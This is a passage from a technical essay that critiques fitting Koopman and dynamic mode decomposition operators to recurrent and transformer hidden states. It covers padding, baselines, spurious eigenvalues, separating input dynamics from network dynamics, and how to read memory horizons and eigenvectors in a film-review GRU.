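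Dropping the weak directions removes the fragility but can also prevent the fit from recovering the correct eigenvalues. In the same example, a single direction accounts for 99% of the total squared length of the three states. A fit that keeps only that direction returns one eigenvalue, about 0.81, which is a blend of 0.9 and 0.7 and describes neither pattern. It is sensible to repeat the fit for several values of r and trust only the eigenvalues that barely change. Instead of truncating, one can add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix that the regression inverts, as Xu and colleagues do for numerical stability.

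Centring matters when the hidden states fluctuate around a point other than zero. Take the one-unit network

h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + 0.5 + x_t,

where a fair coin sets x_t to 1 or −1. The hidden state averages 1, and its deviations from 1 halve at each step apart from new coin flips. The best single multiplier for predicting h_{t+1} from h_t is 0.71, a compromise between the constant part, which persists fully, and the deviations, which do not. After subtracting the mean, the regression returns 0.5. Adding a constant to the list of observables works too, and it separates the two parts: the constant gets an eigenvalue of 1 and the deviations get 0.5. KANN's least-squares formula has no constant term. With 256 units, some combination of them may stand in for one, but it is easy to add the constant and see.

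For an LSTM, the analyst must also decide whether to include the cell state. Naiman and Azencot used an LSTM with 64 units on heartbeats, and their recorded block has 64 columns, so they apparently left the cell state out. When the output gate is nearly closed, the hidden vector is close to zero whatever the cell state is, so two moments can look alike in the recording but have very different successors. Under generalised synchronisation, the hidden vector alone is still a valid set of measurements of the source, but it may be less useful for predicting its own future. If the analyst includes both vectors, she should rescale them first. The hidden vector's entries stay between −1 and 1, but the cell state's can be much larger and would otherwise dominate the choice of directions.

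Start-up steps can change the regression's estimate. In the earlier example of a one-unit network driven by a quarter-turn rotation, with a starting state of 10, the best multiplier is 0.46 over the first eight transitions but 0 once the network has settled. The early transitions are large, so they dominate the sum of squares, and they mostly reflect how fast the starting state's influence decays (a factor of 0.5 per step). KANN includes the start-up steps, but networks usually start from zero, not from a value as large as 10, so the effect on the film-review fit is probably milder. The analyst can measure it by refitting with the sum starting at different steps.

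Finally, she should set aside whole sequences for testing, as in the decoding check. Naiman and Azencot fitted C to a random batch of 64 test reviews and report the prediction error for a batch of 64, but they don't say whether it was the same batch. I expect overfitting to be a minor problem here because there are so many transitions for each unknown.

### How much of the fit comes from padding

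Padding could matter more than any of these choices. Since so few film reviews reach 800 words, padding would make up at least 200 of the 1,000 steps in nearly every sequence if every step were a word. That is about a fifth of all the transitions, and the true share is likely to be much higher because most reviews are far shorter. (The reviews that Naiman and Azencot print contain fragments of words, such as "k ##q ##ed", so a review takes up somewhat more steps than it has words.)

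If the zeros come after the review, the network receives the same input for hundreds of steps and its hidden state probably settles, as it did when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a sentiment network without input. A constant hidden state pushes the fit towards an eigenvalue of 1. If the zeros come first and every sequence starts from the same state, all 64 sequences follow the same path until the first word arrives, so the regression counts that path 64 times.

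If padding fills 80% of the steps in the coin-driven network above, and the network rests at its fixed point, 1, throughout the padding, the uncentred multiplier rises from 0.71 to 0.89. The network's response to real inputs has not changed. Centring removes this distortion here, but only because the resting point equals the average state during the coin flips.

The film-review fit has a leading eigenvalue of 0.9999. A network that keeps a running count of favourable and unfavourable words would produce an eigenvalue close to 1, but so would several hundred steps of padding. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. An easy test would be to refit C using only transitions between real words and check whether the eigenvalue stays at 0.9999. Naiman and Azencot's code package for the method, *KANN*, includes an example notebook for the sentiment task, which would be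 a natural place to start.

### How well KANN predicts

The table gives the fidelity figures for KANN. The film-review and heartbeat figures come from the two versions of the paper, and the copying figure comes from the supplement. The third column is the square root of the second and gives the typical error as a share of the hidden state's length.

| Task | Relative squared error | Typical error | Agreement with the network's classifications |
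|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.095 | 31% | over 99% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.0056 | 7% | over 97% |
| Copying digits | 0.021 | 14% | not reported in this form |

Naiman and Azencot take these results as an empirical justification for replacing the network's update function F with C, but I don't think the results support this. The formula H_t B C Bᵀ predicts one step ahead from the true hidden state at step t. That state already contains the effect of everything the network has read, and the network supplies a new true state at every step. A small error therefore shows that C roughly predicts how far the hidden state moves in one step, and it may not move far.

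KANN's error of 0.095 on film reviews is larger than the 0.07 that persistence achieved in the toy example, but KANN may still do better than persistence on film reviews, since the hidden states there may move more in a step. We can't judge whether 0.095 is good without the persistence error on the same states.

The agreement figures have the same problem. Classifying a review requires only the final hidden state, so one-step prediction means predicting that state from the one before it. If the sequence ends in padding, the two states are probably almost identical, and persistence, which copies the previous state, would reproduce nearly every classification. Even if the sequence ends in words, one more word seldom changes the classification of a long review.

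For heartbeats, an even simpler baseline, calling every beat normal, may agree with the network as often as the linear operator does. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses a signal and reconstructs it, and it labels a beat abnormal when the reconstruction error exceeds 26. Naiman and Azencot measured the operator's agreement with the network on 145 beats, all of them normal, and found it to be "over 97%". They also report a test accuracy of 98.6% for the network, which matches 143 correct answers out of 145. If that accuracy refers to the same beats, the baseline would agree with the network 98.6% of the time, and the operator's agreement is not clearly better than that.

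The supplement contains no persistence baseline, but it does test multi-step prediction on the copying task, in which the network reads three digits, waits through 30 blanks, and then reproduces the digits. The network's recurrent matrix is orthogonal, so multiplying a vector by it preserves the vector's length. Naiman and Azencot kept the first few true hidden states and generated the rest of the 36-step sequence by repeatedly multiplying by C. With three true states, the point at which the network has read all the digits, the readout gave the right output more than 80% of the time. A prediction based on linearising the network at a fixed point scored zero until it was given nearly all the true states.

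This is a much better test than one-step prediction, and C passes it. But it is also close to the easiest case for the method. The inputs barely change after the digits, so the hidden state follows a fixed rule from then on, and the network is already close to linear. In a film review, the hidden state also depends on each new word, which C is not given.

Another comparison in the supplement tests the choice of basis on the film-review task. The relative error was 0.0347 with both the singular value basis and principal components, but 0.973 with a Fourier basis. (Naiman and Azencot do not explain why the first figure differs from the 0.095 reported elsewhere.) The Fourier version did barely better than predicting a hidden state of all zeros, which always gives a relative error of exactly 1. Yet its dominant eigenvalues differed from the others by only 0.02 on average, and its eigenvectors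 highlighted similar words. Naiman and Azencot conclude that the method is robust to the choice of basis. But plausible eigenvalues and sensible highlighted words may not require a good fit, in which case they are weak evidence for one.

A better test would run as follows.

1. Fit C on one set of sequences, without padding or start-up steps.
2. On other sequences, take the true hidden state at step t and predict the state m steps later as h_t B Cᵐ Bᵀ, for several values of m.
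3. For each m, compute the same error for persistence and for a constant prediction equal to the average hidden state.
4. Report how much of the better baseline's error C removes.

The methods' prediction errors differ more at longer horizons. In the hand-worked example, the error of persistence, which predicts that the state won't change, grows from about 0.07 after one step to 0.33 after two. But if a network reads unpredictable inputs, an operator without access to them can't predict well at long horizons, and the average state becomes the baseline for comparison.

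### Spurious eigenvalues

The fitted matrix C can predict well overall and still have eigenvalues that correspond to nothing in the underlying system. A 256-by-256 matrix always has 256 eigenvalues, counting repeats, even if the Koopman operator has none that the hidden units can express. Xu and colleagues call the appearance of these false eigenvalues spectral pollution. The average prediction error does not reveal them because it mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance.

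Residual dynamic mode decomposition tests eigenvalues one at a time. Take an eigenvalue λ of C with eigenvector v, so that Cv = λv, and compute the number u_t = h_t B v at every step. If v really represents an eigenfunction of the Koopman operator, u is multiplied by λ at each step. The residual measures how far this fails:

res² = Σ_t |u_{t+1} − λu_t|² / Σ_t |u_t|².

A residual of 0 means the pattern evolves exactly as its eigenvalue implies. The analyst sets a threshold and discards the eigenvalues whose residuals exceed it. As the data grows, the computed residual for a deterministic source converges to the true residual, which is an average over all source states.

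For the quarter-turn rotation, the best linear fit to the one-unit network has the eigenvalue 0 once the network has settled. Its residual, |u_{t+1}| relative to |u_t|, is exactly 1 over a full cycle. The test correctly rejects 0, which is not an eigenvalue of the rotation's Koopman operator. When we add a second unit that copies cos θ, the fit returns the eigenvalues i and −i, which describe a quarter turn, and both have a residual of 0.

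But on the one-unit network, the test removes the only eigenvalue without finding i and −i. Filtering can delete false eigenvalues, but it cannot find true ones that the dictionary failed to produce. Xu and colleagues developed ResKoopNet to fix this weakness. It trains a neural network to choose the dictionary, aiming to minimise the sum of squared residuals. Training alternates between computing K by the usual regression and adjusting the dictionary by gradient descent. The dictionary always includes a constant and the original coordinates, which helps to prevent trivial solutions.

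With the same dictionary, ResKoopNet and extended DMD compute the same matrix, so any gain comes from the dictionary. Xu and colleagues report that on a frictionless pendulum, whose eigenvalues should all have magnitude 1, ResKoopNet recovered the full spectrum with far fewer observables than residual DMD needed. They also tested it on turbulence and mouse brain recordings, but not on an artificial recurrent network. Naiman and Azencot do not report residuals for their eigenvalues.

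The residual test is harder to apply to text than to the pendulum because a large residual can come from either a false eigenvalue or an unpredictable input. For example, the network h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t with coin-flip inputs has 0.5 as an eigenvalue of its stochastic Koopman operator. But h_{t+1} − 0.5h_t equals the next coin flip, so the residual is 0.87, and a strict threshold would reject the correct eigenvalue.

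There is a way round this if the analyst can draw two independent continuations of the same past. Write u′ and u″ for the two next values. Instead of squaring one error, she multiplies the two errors and averages the products:

average of (u′ − λu)(u″ − λu), for real λ.

The randomness in the two continuations is independent, so it cancels on average, and only the systematic error remains. In the coin example the average is 0, as it should be. Two continuations of the same opening are easy to get from a simulated source but hard to get from film reviews, because hardly any two reviews share a long opening and then diverge.

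Padding can make a spurious eigenvalue pass the residual test. If the hidden state stays constant during padding, then u_{t+1} = u_t exactly, so an eigenvalue of 1 that comes from padding has a residual of 0 on the padded steps. The analyst should therefore compute residuals only on real words.

### The same regression across transformer layers

A transformer's residual stream passes from layer to layer much as a recurrent network's hidden state passes from word to word. Kayal and Dashti applied DMD to the residual stream, treating depth as time. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. For each subject, they fitted a single rank-100 operator to all the layer-to-layer transitions.

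Given the true state at one layer, the operator predicted the state at the next layer with an average relative error of 18%. This error is not squared, unlike KANN's. The average squared error is about 0.09, almost the same as the 0.095 for film reviews.

Unlike Naiman and Azencot, Kayal and Dashti report a persistence baseline. On five subjects, the error was 0.245 for persistence and 0.190 for DMD, a reduction of 22%. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from each layer changing its input only slightly, and the operator adds a modest improvement. They evaluated the operator on the same transitions they fitted it to, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

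The fit varies greatly with depth. The share of variance explained is about 0.99 for most of the middle layers, but only 0.73 for the last layer and slightly below zero for the first. "Variance explained" here is 1 minus the squared relative error, so a negative value means the operator does worse than predicting zeros, and a relative error of 0.245 still counts as 94%. Kayal and Dashti report the persistence error only as an average over layers, so it is unclear how much of the variance in the middle layers persistence alone would explain.

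They also tried a kernel version, which in principle allows a much richer set of observables. Its best error was 0.64, and they concluded that a linear operator was enough, but that error is also far worse than persistence. Adding nonlinear functions to the original coordinates cannot worsen the fit to the same data, so this result probably reflects the particular kernel and its settings. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) instead train an autoencoder to find coordinates in which the passage through a network's layers is linear. They used the resulting model to make small classifiers forget a chosen class.

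A more basic objection is to using one operator for all the layers. The Koopman operator as defined earlier belongs to a single fixed rule, such as the F that a recurrent network applies at every step. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) points out that the map from layer to layer in a transformer is non-autonomous, meaning that the rule changes between layers, because each layer has its own weights.

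A single linear operator fitted across several layers can misdescribe each of them. Suppose the first of two layers doubles a number and the second halves it, so that 1 becomes 2 and then 1 again. The least-squares multiplier for both transitions is (1·2 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8. Neither layer shrinks the number by a fifth, as this multiplier would, and the two together leave it unchanged.

One solution is to fit a separate operator for each layer, as Kim and colleagues did in 2026 to predict unstable training. An eigenvalue then describes only one layer and no longer gives a rate of decay over many steps. Fitting each layer separately also takes more data. With 100 questions per subject, each layer has only 100 transitions, which an operator of rank 100 can usually fit exactly. As a compromise, Kayal and Dashti suggest fitting one operator for each block of neighbouring layers.

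The operator can still be used purely for description. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions into two halves and fitted an operator to each half. The leading modes of one half matched those of the same subject's other half 97% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The fit therefore captures something stable about how the model processes a subject. They did not check whether the directions of greatest variance, which can be computed without fitting any dynamics, would match as often.

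For a closer counterpart to a recurrent network, an analyst can fix one layer and follow the newest word's hidden state as the model generates text, which Jaca and colleagues call the horizontal trajectory. The weights are the same at every step, and when the model always picks the most probable next word, the text so far determines everything that follows. Each hidden state is only a partial measurement of that text, so the earlier checks for merged states apply here too.

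## Telling the input's dynamics from the network's own

Even when a fitted operator passes every test so far, an analyst can mistake which system it describes. If hidden states are measurements of the source, as assumed, the fitted operator C approximates the dynamics of the source map φ. Yet Naiman and Azencot interpret C's eigenvalues as properties of the network, such as how long it retains a word. The two interpretations can differ greatly, as a network with two units shows.

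### The two-unit rotation

Take the earlier one-unit network, h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + cos θ_t, whose source advances θ by a quarter turn at each step. Once settled, it follows h₁ = 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ. Now add a second unit that copies the input, h₂ = cos θ. A quarter turn changes cos θ to −sin θ and sin θ to cos θ, so the next values are

h₁′ = 0.4 cos θ − 0.8 sin θ
h₂′ = −sin θ.

The two units together determine sin θ, which equals 2.5h₁ − 2h₂. Substituting this gives

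h₁′ = −2h₁ + 2h₂
h₂′ = −2.5h₁ + 2h₂.

This linear rule is exact for every settled state. Its eigenvalues, i and −i, both have magnitude 1, which would imply an infinite memory horizon if they described the network's own dynamics. But the pattern in the hidden states persists only because the input does. As before, the influence of the first unit's starting value halves at every step, falling below 1% of its original size after seven, and the second unit has no memory.

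The network's own rate, 0.5, has no effect on these eigenvalues. If the recurrent weight is w instead of 0.5, the first unit settles to (cos θ + w sin θ)/(1 + w²). As long as w is not zero, the two units still determine sin θ, and the eigenvalues are still i and −i. A network with w = 0.01 loses 99% of its starting state in one step, and one with w = 0.99 takes 458 steps to lose as much, but the fit gives the same eigenvalues for both. If we instead keep the network the same and slow the source to a twelfth of a turn per step, the eigenvalues change to a pair that describes a 30° rotation.

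The same thing happens whenever a network synchronises with its source through a one-to-one map f. The rule that takes one settled hidden state to the next is then f∘φ∘f⁻¹, the source map φ with its states relabelled. Relabelling does not change Koopman eigenvalues. The network affects only which of them a linear fit can find, because the fit uses the network's units as its observables.

### Inputs that are only partly predictable

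The confusion is worst when the source is perfectly predictable. It disappears in the earlier coin-driven network because past flips contain no information about the next one, so the regression recovers the network's own weight of 0.5.

Most inputs fall somewhere in between. Suppose each input is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. With a network weight of 0.5, the best multiplier for predicting the next hidden state from the present one is

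(0.5 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.966.

This is higher than either rate. An analyst who took it for the network's memory would calculate a horizon of about 131 steps at a threshold of 0.01, when the true horizon is 7. *BRAID* (2025), which models recordings of brain activity, similarly warns that if the model leaves out external inputs, their dynamics can be mistaken for the brain's own.

Film reviews have a slow input variable of this kind. A favourable review tends to contain favourable words throughout, so its overall tone barely changes from the first word to the last. That alone could produce an eigenvalue near 1. A quick check is to feed the network sequences of words drawn at random from many reviews and refit C. Shuffling words within each review would not be enough, because it leaves the tone intact.

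### Tests that cancel or remove the input

For a linear network, h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, the inputs cancel when we subtract two runs that received the same inputs, so the difference between them follows d_t = A d_{t−1} and depends only on the network's own matrix. In a nonlinear network the inputs still influence how fast the runs merge. But if the update function F contracts with constant c, as in the theorem of Grigoryeva and colleagues, the difference shrinks to at most c times its previous size at each step, however slowly the source changes.

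There are several ways to exploit this, and they need different levels of access.

| Test | Access needed | Result for the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fit to settled states | States-only | i and −i |
| Two different openings, then the same continuation | States-only | Difference halves at each step |
| Push away from the usual path | Full | 0.5 for h₁, 0 for h₂ |
| Run with zero input | States-only, if the network accepts zero as an input | 0.5 and 0 |
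| Fit with a separate input term | States-only, with the inputs recorded | 0.5 and 0, if the inputs vary enough |

Setting the starting hidden state directly requires full access to the network, but an analyst can do much the same thing by giving the network two unrelated openings, each followed by the same text, and measuring how quickly the hidden states converge once the shared text begins. This tests only the differences in hidden state that real openings produce.

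With full access, she can add a small vector to the hidden state in the middle of a run and compare the result with an undisturbed run. She can choose the vector's direction, for example along an eigenvector of C, to test whether a disturbance there lasts as long as its eigenvalue implies. Larger pushes can reveal memory that small ones don't. In the earlier one-bit network, h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), the effect of a small push dies out, but a push past zero flips the bit and the difference never fades.

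When the input is zero, no source drives the network, so the plain regression is the right one. Starting from the settled state (0.8, 1), the two-unit network passes through (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0), and these three states are enough to recover the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0. If the padding in the film-review data comes after the words and enters the network as zeros, those steps are already a zero-input run, so they help describe the network even though they distort a description of the source.

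The drawback is that a network may behave differently without input than it does at work. This is a real concern for gated networks, in which the input sets how much of the state to keep. Consider

h_t = (0.5 + 0.4x_t)h_{t−1} + x_t,

where a fair coin sets x_t to 1 or −1. With zero input, a disturbance halves at each step. With the coin, each step multiplies it by either 0.9 or 0.1, so after ten steps with five of each, about 0.000006 of it remains. That is a factor of 0.3 per step, and the zero-input rate would have predicted a remainder more than 160 times as large. To measure forgetting on real text, the analyst should therefore disturb the network while it reads real text.

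### A regression with the input as a separate term

When the analyst has only recordings, she can put the inputs into the regression:

h_{t+1} ≈ A h_t + B x_{t+1}.

*Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) presents a method, DMDc, for systems that someone is steering. The motivating example is infectious disease. During a vaccination campaign, someone looking only at infection counts might conclude that the disease is dying out by itself. DMDc joins each state and its input into one vector, then uses least squares to fit the current state's effect on the next state (A) and the input's effect (B) together. If every input is zero, DMDc reduces to plain dynamic mode decomposition.

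In the first example from Proctor and colleagues, a controller hides an instability. On its own, one coordinate would grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, but the controller subtracts the coordinate's present value from its next one, so the recorded values are 4, 2, 1, 0.5. Plain DMD would return a factor of 0.5, which implies a stable system. They recovered the true 1.5, but they gave the method the correct B. The data alone could not have determined the factor, because the input is always minus the coordinate, so any growth factor a and input weight b with a − b = 0.5 fit perfectly. The pseudo-inverse picks the smallest such pair, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25, while the true values are a = 1.5 and b = 1.

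The settled rotation has the same defect. The next input is cos θ one step later, which equals −2.5h₁ + 2h₂, so the hidden state already determines it. Whatever two numbers we choose for B, the matrix

```
      [ −2    2 ]
A  =  [ −2.5  2 ]  −  B [ −2.5  2 ]
```

fits every step exactly. With B = (0, 0) we get the source's eigenvalues, i and −i. With B = (1, 1) we get the network's, 0.5 and 0. The pseudo-inverse returns a compromise whose eigenvalues have magnitude of about 0.30 and belong to neither.

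The property that makes hidden states good measurements of the source also makes this separation harder. If f is one-to-one and the source is deterministic, h_t determines the source state and hence the next input. On the one-unit network, which cannot represent the rotation, DMDc works perfectly and returns 0.5. Adding the unit that let the plain fit succeed makes DMDc fail. In a nonlinear network, the next input may be a nonlinear function of the hidden state. A linear regression can then still estimate separate effects for the two, but the estimates depend on the shape of that function.

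An analyst can measure the problem before fitting by using linear regression to predict each x_{t+1} from h_t. If R² is 0.99, the variance of a single input's estimated weight is 100 times what it would be if the state and input were uncorrelated. The remedy is to use data in which the state doesn't determine the input, such as start-up steps or sequences with a random component. The problem is fairly mild in prose, because the next word is hard to predict. For the film-review network, the input term would add 128 columns to a regression that has 256, and the recorded batch has more than enough transitions to fit the larger regression.

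The estimate of A also depends on pairing each step with the correct input. The input that produces h_{t+1} is x_{t+1}. If the analyst uses x_t instead, the fit to the settled one-unit network is still perfect, but A changes from 0.5 to −2, which would describe a strongly unstable network.

### Three systems with the same average path

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the problem because they often don't know what inputs a brain region receives. Galgali and colleagues showed in 2023 how little an average recording then reveals, by choosing inputs that gave three different systems the same average trajectory. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, extended the construction. Their three systems each had two coordinates:

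- a nonlinear system with two stable fixed points;
- a linear system with a line attractor;
- a linear system that settles to a single point.

They simulated the nonlinear system and recorded its average path. They then set each linear system's input at every step to the difference between the next point on that path and where the system would go without input. For example, to follow the path 1, 2, 3, a unit with weight 0.5 needs inputs of 1.5 and 2, while a unit with weight 0.9 needs 1.1 and 1.2. They also adjusted the noise so that the spread around the average matched at every step.

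A distance that compares average paths could not distinguish the three systems, nor could one that also compares the spread at each step. The paper's own measure, causal optimal transport distance, could distinguish them because it includes the covariances between different steps, which depend on the dynamics. For example, a unit with weight 0.5 and noise variance 0.75 and a unit with weight 0.9 and noise variance 0.19 both have a total variance of 1, but the correlation between successive values is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. DSA, an earlier measure that compares fitted linear operators, also distinguished the systems with the best choice of its two settings, but failed with some other choices.

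If a linear system receives the same input on every trial, subtracting the average path removes the input's effect. The remaining fluctuations depend only on the dynamics matrix A and the noise, so they are informative about the network's own dynamics. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024) had already used such fluctuations to separate recurrent dynamics from input in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*. A trained artificial network usually has no noise, so an analyst would have to inject some, which amounts to running many small perturbation tests at once.

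Much of this difficulty is avoidable for artificial networks, because the analyst knows the inputs and can record them. KANN discards them, which needlessly leaves its user in the position of a neuroscientist who cannot record a circuit's inputs.

### InputDSA

*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) combined the separate input term with a comparison between systems. The method fits A and B to each system, then rotates one system's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible. It compares the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on, which give the effect of an input immediately, one step later, two steps later, and so on. After the alignment, the analyst can also compare the A's and the B's separately.

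They added a new fitting method, Subspace DMDc, because DMDc gets B wrong when the recording covers only some of the units. An input also reaches the unrecorded units, which later pass its effect on to the recorded ones. Subspace DMDc uses past inputs and measurements to estimate the missing part of the state. The same problem arises when someone records an LSTM's hidden vector without its cell state.

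In the main test, Huang and colleagues built four kinds of random recurrent network by combining two recurrent matrices with two input matrices. Each network had 20 units, and they recorded two of them for 5,000 steps. They ran each kind four times, with new inputs each time, and checked whether the estimated distances grouped the 16 runs correctly. The silhouette score measures how cleanly the groups separate, and its best value is 1. One set of networks gave the following scores.

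| Fitting method | Grouping by recurrent dynamics | Grouping by input effect |
|---|---|---|
| DMD, no input term | 0.60 | not available |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace DMDc also consistently gave the best separation across 100 random repetitions. However, all the networks received the same kind of input, smoothed random noise. Shared input dynamics distort all the fits in a similar way, so the distortion may largely cancel when the networks are compared, which may be why plain DMD did fairly well. A harder test would use networks that have the same A but receive inputs with very different dynamics, as in the rotation example.

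Similar caution applies to the robustness results. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the inputs until the error was nearly as large as the signal, the correlation between the resulting distances and the original ones mostly stayed above 0.75. For networks trained on a reaching task, even replacing the inputs with random numbers barely degraded the distances between recurrent dynamics. They count this as robustness, but a regression given irrelevant inputs is close to a regression given none. So the input term seems to have contributed little to the comparison of recurrent dynamics on that task.

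Huang and colleagues also applied the method to 15 networks trained to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind. The best five succeeded in 20% to 65% of 200 trials and the worst five never did. The successful networks responded to inputs in similar ways, while recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups. These results may not show what makes a good tracker, because each network's movements determine its next input. The input therefore depends on the state, as it did with the controller that hid the factor of 1.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the input's dynamics from the network's can be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state or synchronised with it. They also note that the method assumes inputs add to the state, which is not true of gated networks.

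In recordings from rats that listened for clicks and then chose a side, they found the expected shift around the moment the animal committed to a choice. A measure of how strongly inputs can move the neural activity fell by a median of 48%. DMDc did not reveal a similar change, probably because the electrodes record only a small fraction of the neurons.

In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) later applied the method to 100 random recurrent networks that controlled simulated walking and swimming bodies. Subspace DMDc was numerically unstable and gave distances above a million, so they used DMDc instead. They report that successful networks had similar dynamics while unsuccessful ones varied, but they trained each network only once. Their formula also pairs each step with the previous input instead of the one that drives it. If their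 code does the same, the split between A and B is unreliable, as the jump from 0.5 to −2 shows.

### Which question each fit answers

A plain fit to settled hidden states shows what the network tracks in its input. In the two-unit example, finding i and −i shows that the units carry the whole rotation in a linear form, which one unit could not do. An analyst who wants to know which rhythms and trends of a heartbeat the network follows should use this fit.

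How long the network would retain information after the input stopped depends on F. Measuring this requires a disturbance, a zero-input run, or a regression in which the inputs vary independently enough of the state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues addressed this question by holding the input of their sentiment networks at zero, and found eigenvalues close to 1. KANN's eigenvalue of 0.9999 for film reviews comes from a plain fit and may reflect the network's memory, the steady tone of each review, or padding. Refitting on real words, with the word vectors as a separate term, would help to distinguish these. If A still has an eigenvalue near 1, the network itself probably holds the information, and if that eigenvalue falls well below 1, much of the apparent memory came from the reviews.

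## Reading the eigenvalues and eigenvectors

After identifying which system a fitted operator describes, an analyst still has to work out what its eigenvectors mean for the task. Naiman and Azencot attempt this for networks that classify film reviews, reconstruct heartbeats and copy digits. Their interpretations are specific enough to check, but several need more evidence than Naiman and Azencot give.

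### Splitting the hidden state into components

Write a hidden state in KANN's basis as the row h̃_t = h_t B. Put the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C in the columns of a matrix V, and let u₁, u₂, … be the rows of its inverse. (This requires a full set of eigenvectors, which a matrix fitted to real data almost always has.) The hidden state is then a sum of fixed patterns:

h̃_t = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, where a_j = h̃_t v_j.

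Applying C multiplies each amount a_j by its eigenvalue λ_j and leaves its pattern u_j unchanged, so each component (a pattern and its amount) evolves independently of the others. If the hidden states are measurements of the source, a_j is also an approximate eigenfunction of the Koopman operator.

The patterns need not be perpendicular, which makes the components less intuitive than they sound. Take

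```
C  =  [ 0.9  0   ]
      [ 0.1  0.8 ]
```

The matrix has eigenvalue 0.9 with eigenvector (1, 0), and eigenvalue 0.8 with eigenvector (−1, 1). The state (0, 1) is the sum of these two eigenvectors.

| Step | Amount of (1, 0) | Amount of (−1, 1) | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
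| 6 | 0.531 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.262 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.012 |

The first hidden unit rises for six steps even though both components shrink at every step. The two components initially cancel in that unit, but one shrinks faster than the other, so they cancel less over time. A large component therefore does not necessarily have a large effect on the hidden state.

When two eigenvalues form a complex-conjugate pair, a real hidden state always has coefficients of equal magnitude along their eigenvectors, so an analyst has to interpret the two together.

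### Ranking components at each step

To decide which components matter, Naiman and Azencot use the projection magnitude, which is the size of the amount at step t:

s(j, h_t) = |a_j|.

They rank the components by summing each one's size over time and averaging over a batch. They also shade each word of a review according to the size of the chosen components just after the network reads it, with darker shades for larger components.

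The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because doubling v_j and halving u_j leaves C unchanged but doubles the projection magnitude |a_j|. Standard software scales every v_j to length 1, but the lengths of the u_j can still differ greatly. Multiplying |a_j| by the length of u_j removes the dependence on scale, because the product is the length of the component in the hidden state.

For a slow component, the shading at a given word mostly reflects earlier words, because the component stays large long after the word that raised it. The new word's contribution is closer to a_j(t) − λ_j a_j(t−1), the part of the amount not predicted from the previous step. This difference also keeps its sign, so it shows the direction of the contribution, which the projection magnitude does not.

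### Memory horizons in the film-review network

The preprint gives a formula for the memory horizon, τ(ε) = log ε / log|λ|. The main text of the conference paper omits it and states only that eigenvectors with |λ| close to 1 carry information across long word sequences. The formula applies only when |λ| is below 1. The horizon is infinite when |λ| is exactly 1, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number when |λ| is above 1.

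Naiman and Azencot's film-review network is a GRU trained on IMDB reviews, with a test accuracy of about 87%. The operator they fitted to 64 test reviews has four eigenvalues with modulus above 0.99. The table gives each eigenvalue's horizon at ε = 0.01 and two figures that are easier to relate to a review.

| Eigenvalue | Memory horizon | Steps to halve | Left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
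| 0.9999 | about 46,000 | about 6,900 | 98% |
| 0.9965 | about 1,313 | 198 | 50% |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (two eigenvalues) | about 793 | 119 | 31% |

Naiman and Azencot put all four horizons above 800, but the complex pair's is slightly below that. More importantly, the choice of ε makes the components look more alike than they are. All four horizons exceed the length of nearly every review, yet over 200 steps the pair shrinks by more than two thirds while the first component barely changes.

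The longest horizon is also very uncertain. An eigenvalue reported as 0.9999 could be anywhere from 0.99985 to 0.99995, which corresponds to horizons of about 31,000 to 92,000 steps. Sequences of 1,000 steps are too short to determine which horizon is right.

The imaginary part of the pair probably has no meaning for the task. It implies a rotation that takes about 1,800 steps to complete, by which time the components have shrunk to 0.003% of their original size. Noise in the data can easily turn two nearly equal real eigenvalues into such a pair.

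### What the slow components respond to

Naiman and Azencot hypothesised that the first two components count favourable words and the complex pair counts unfavourable ones. They tested this by applying the readout separately to each group's share of the hidden state. In all 64 reviews, the output was below 0.5 for the first group and above 0.5 for the second.

KANN does not subtract the average hidden state before fitting, so the consistency they treat as confirmation may only mean that one of the slow components holds that average. That component's contribution to the readout would then be the same for every review, favourable or not. If a component counts favourable words, its amount at the end of a review should rise with their number, which is easy to check.

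The shaded reviews are more suggestive. In one favourable review, the first group grew at several favourable words, including "amazing" and "special". In an unfavourable review, the pair grew at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". The method missed some words, such as "good" in the favourable review.

The supplement reports this measurement over the whole test set, using a separate word-level classifier to decide which words are favourable or unfavourable. A word counts as identified if the projection magnitude is at least 0.5. By this standard, the components identified 62.3% of favourable words and 74.0% of unfavourable ones.

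These percentages mean little without the figure for neutral words, which the supplement does not give. Suppose a component with eigenvalue 0.9965 reaches 0.6 at some word and then receives no further input. It would stay above 0.5 for about 52 more steps, and every word in that stretch would count as identified, even if it was neutral.

The supplement also describes an unfavourable review in which the projection magnitude falls at "excellent" and rises sharply at "bad". A single running score would behave this way if favourable words moved it in one direction and unfavourable words in the other, whereas a separate counter of unfavourable words should not change at "excellent".

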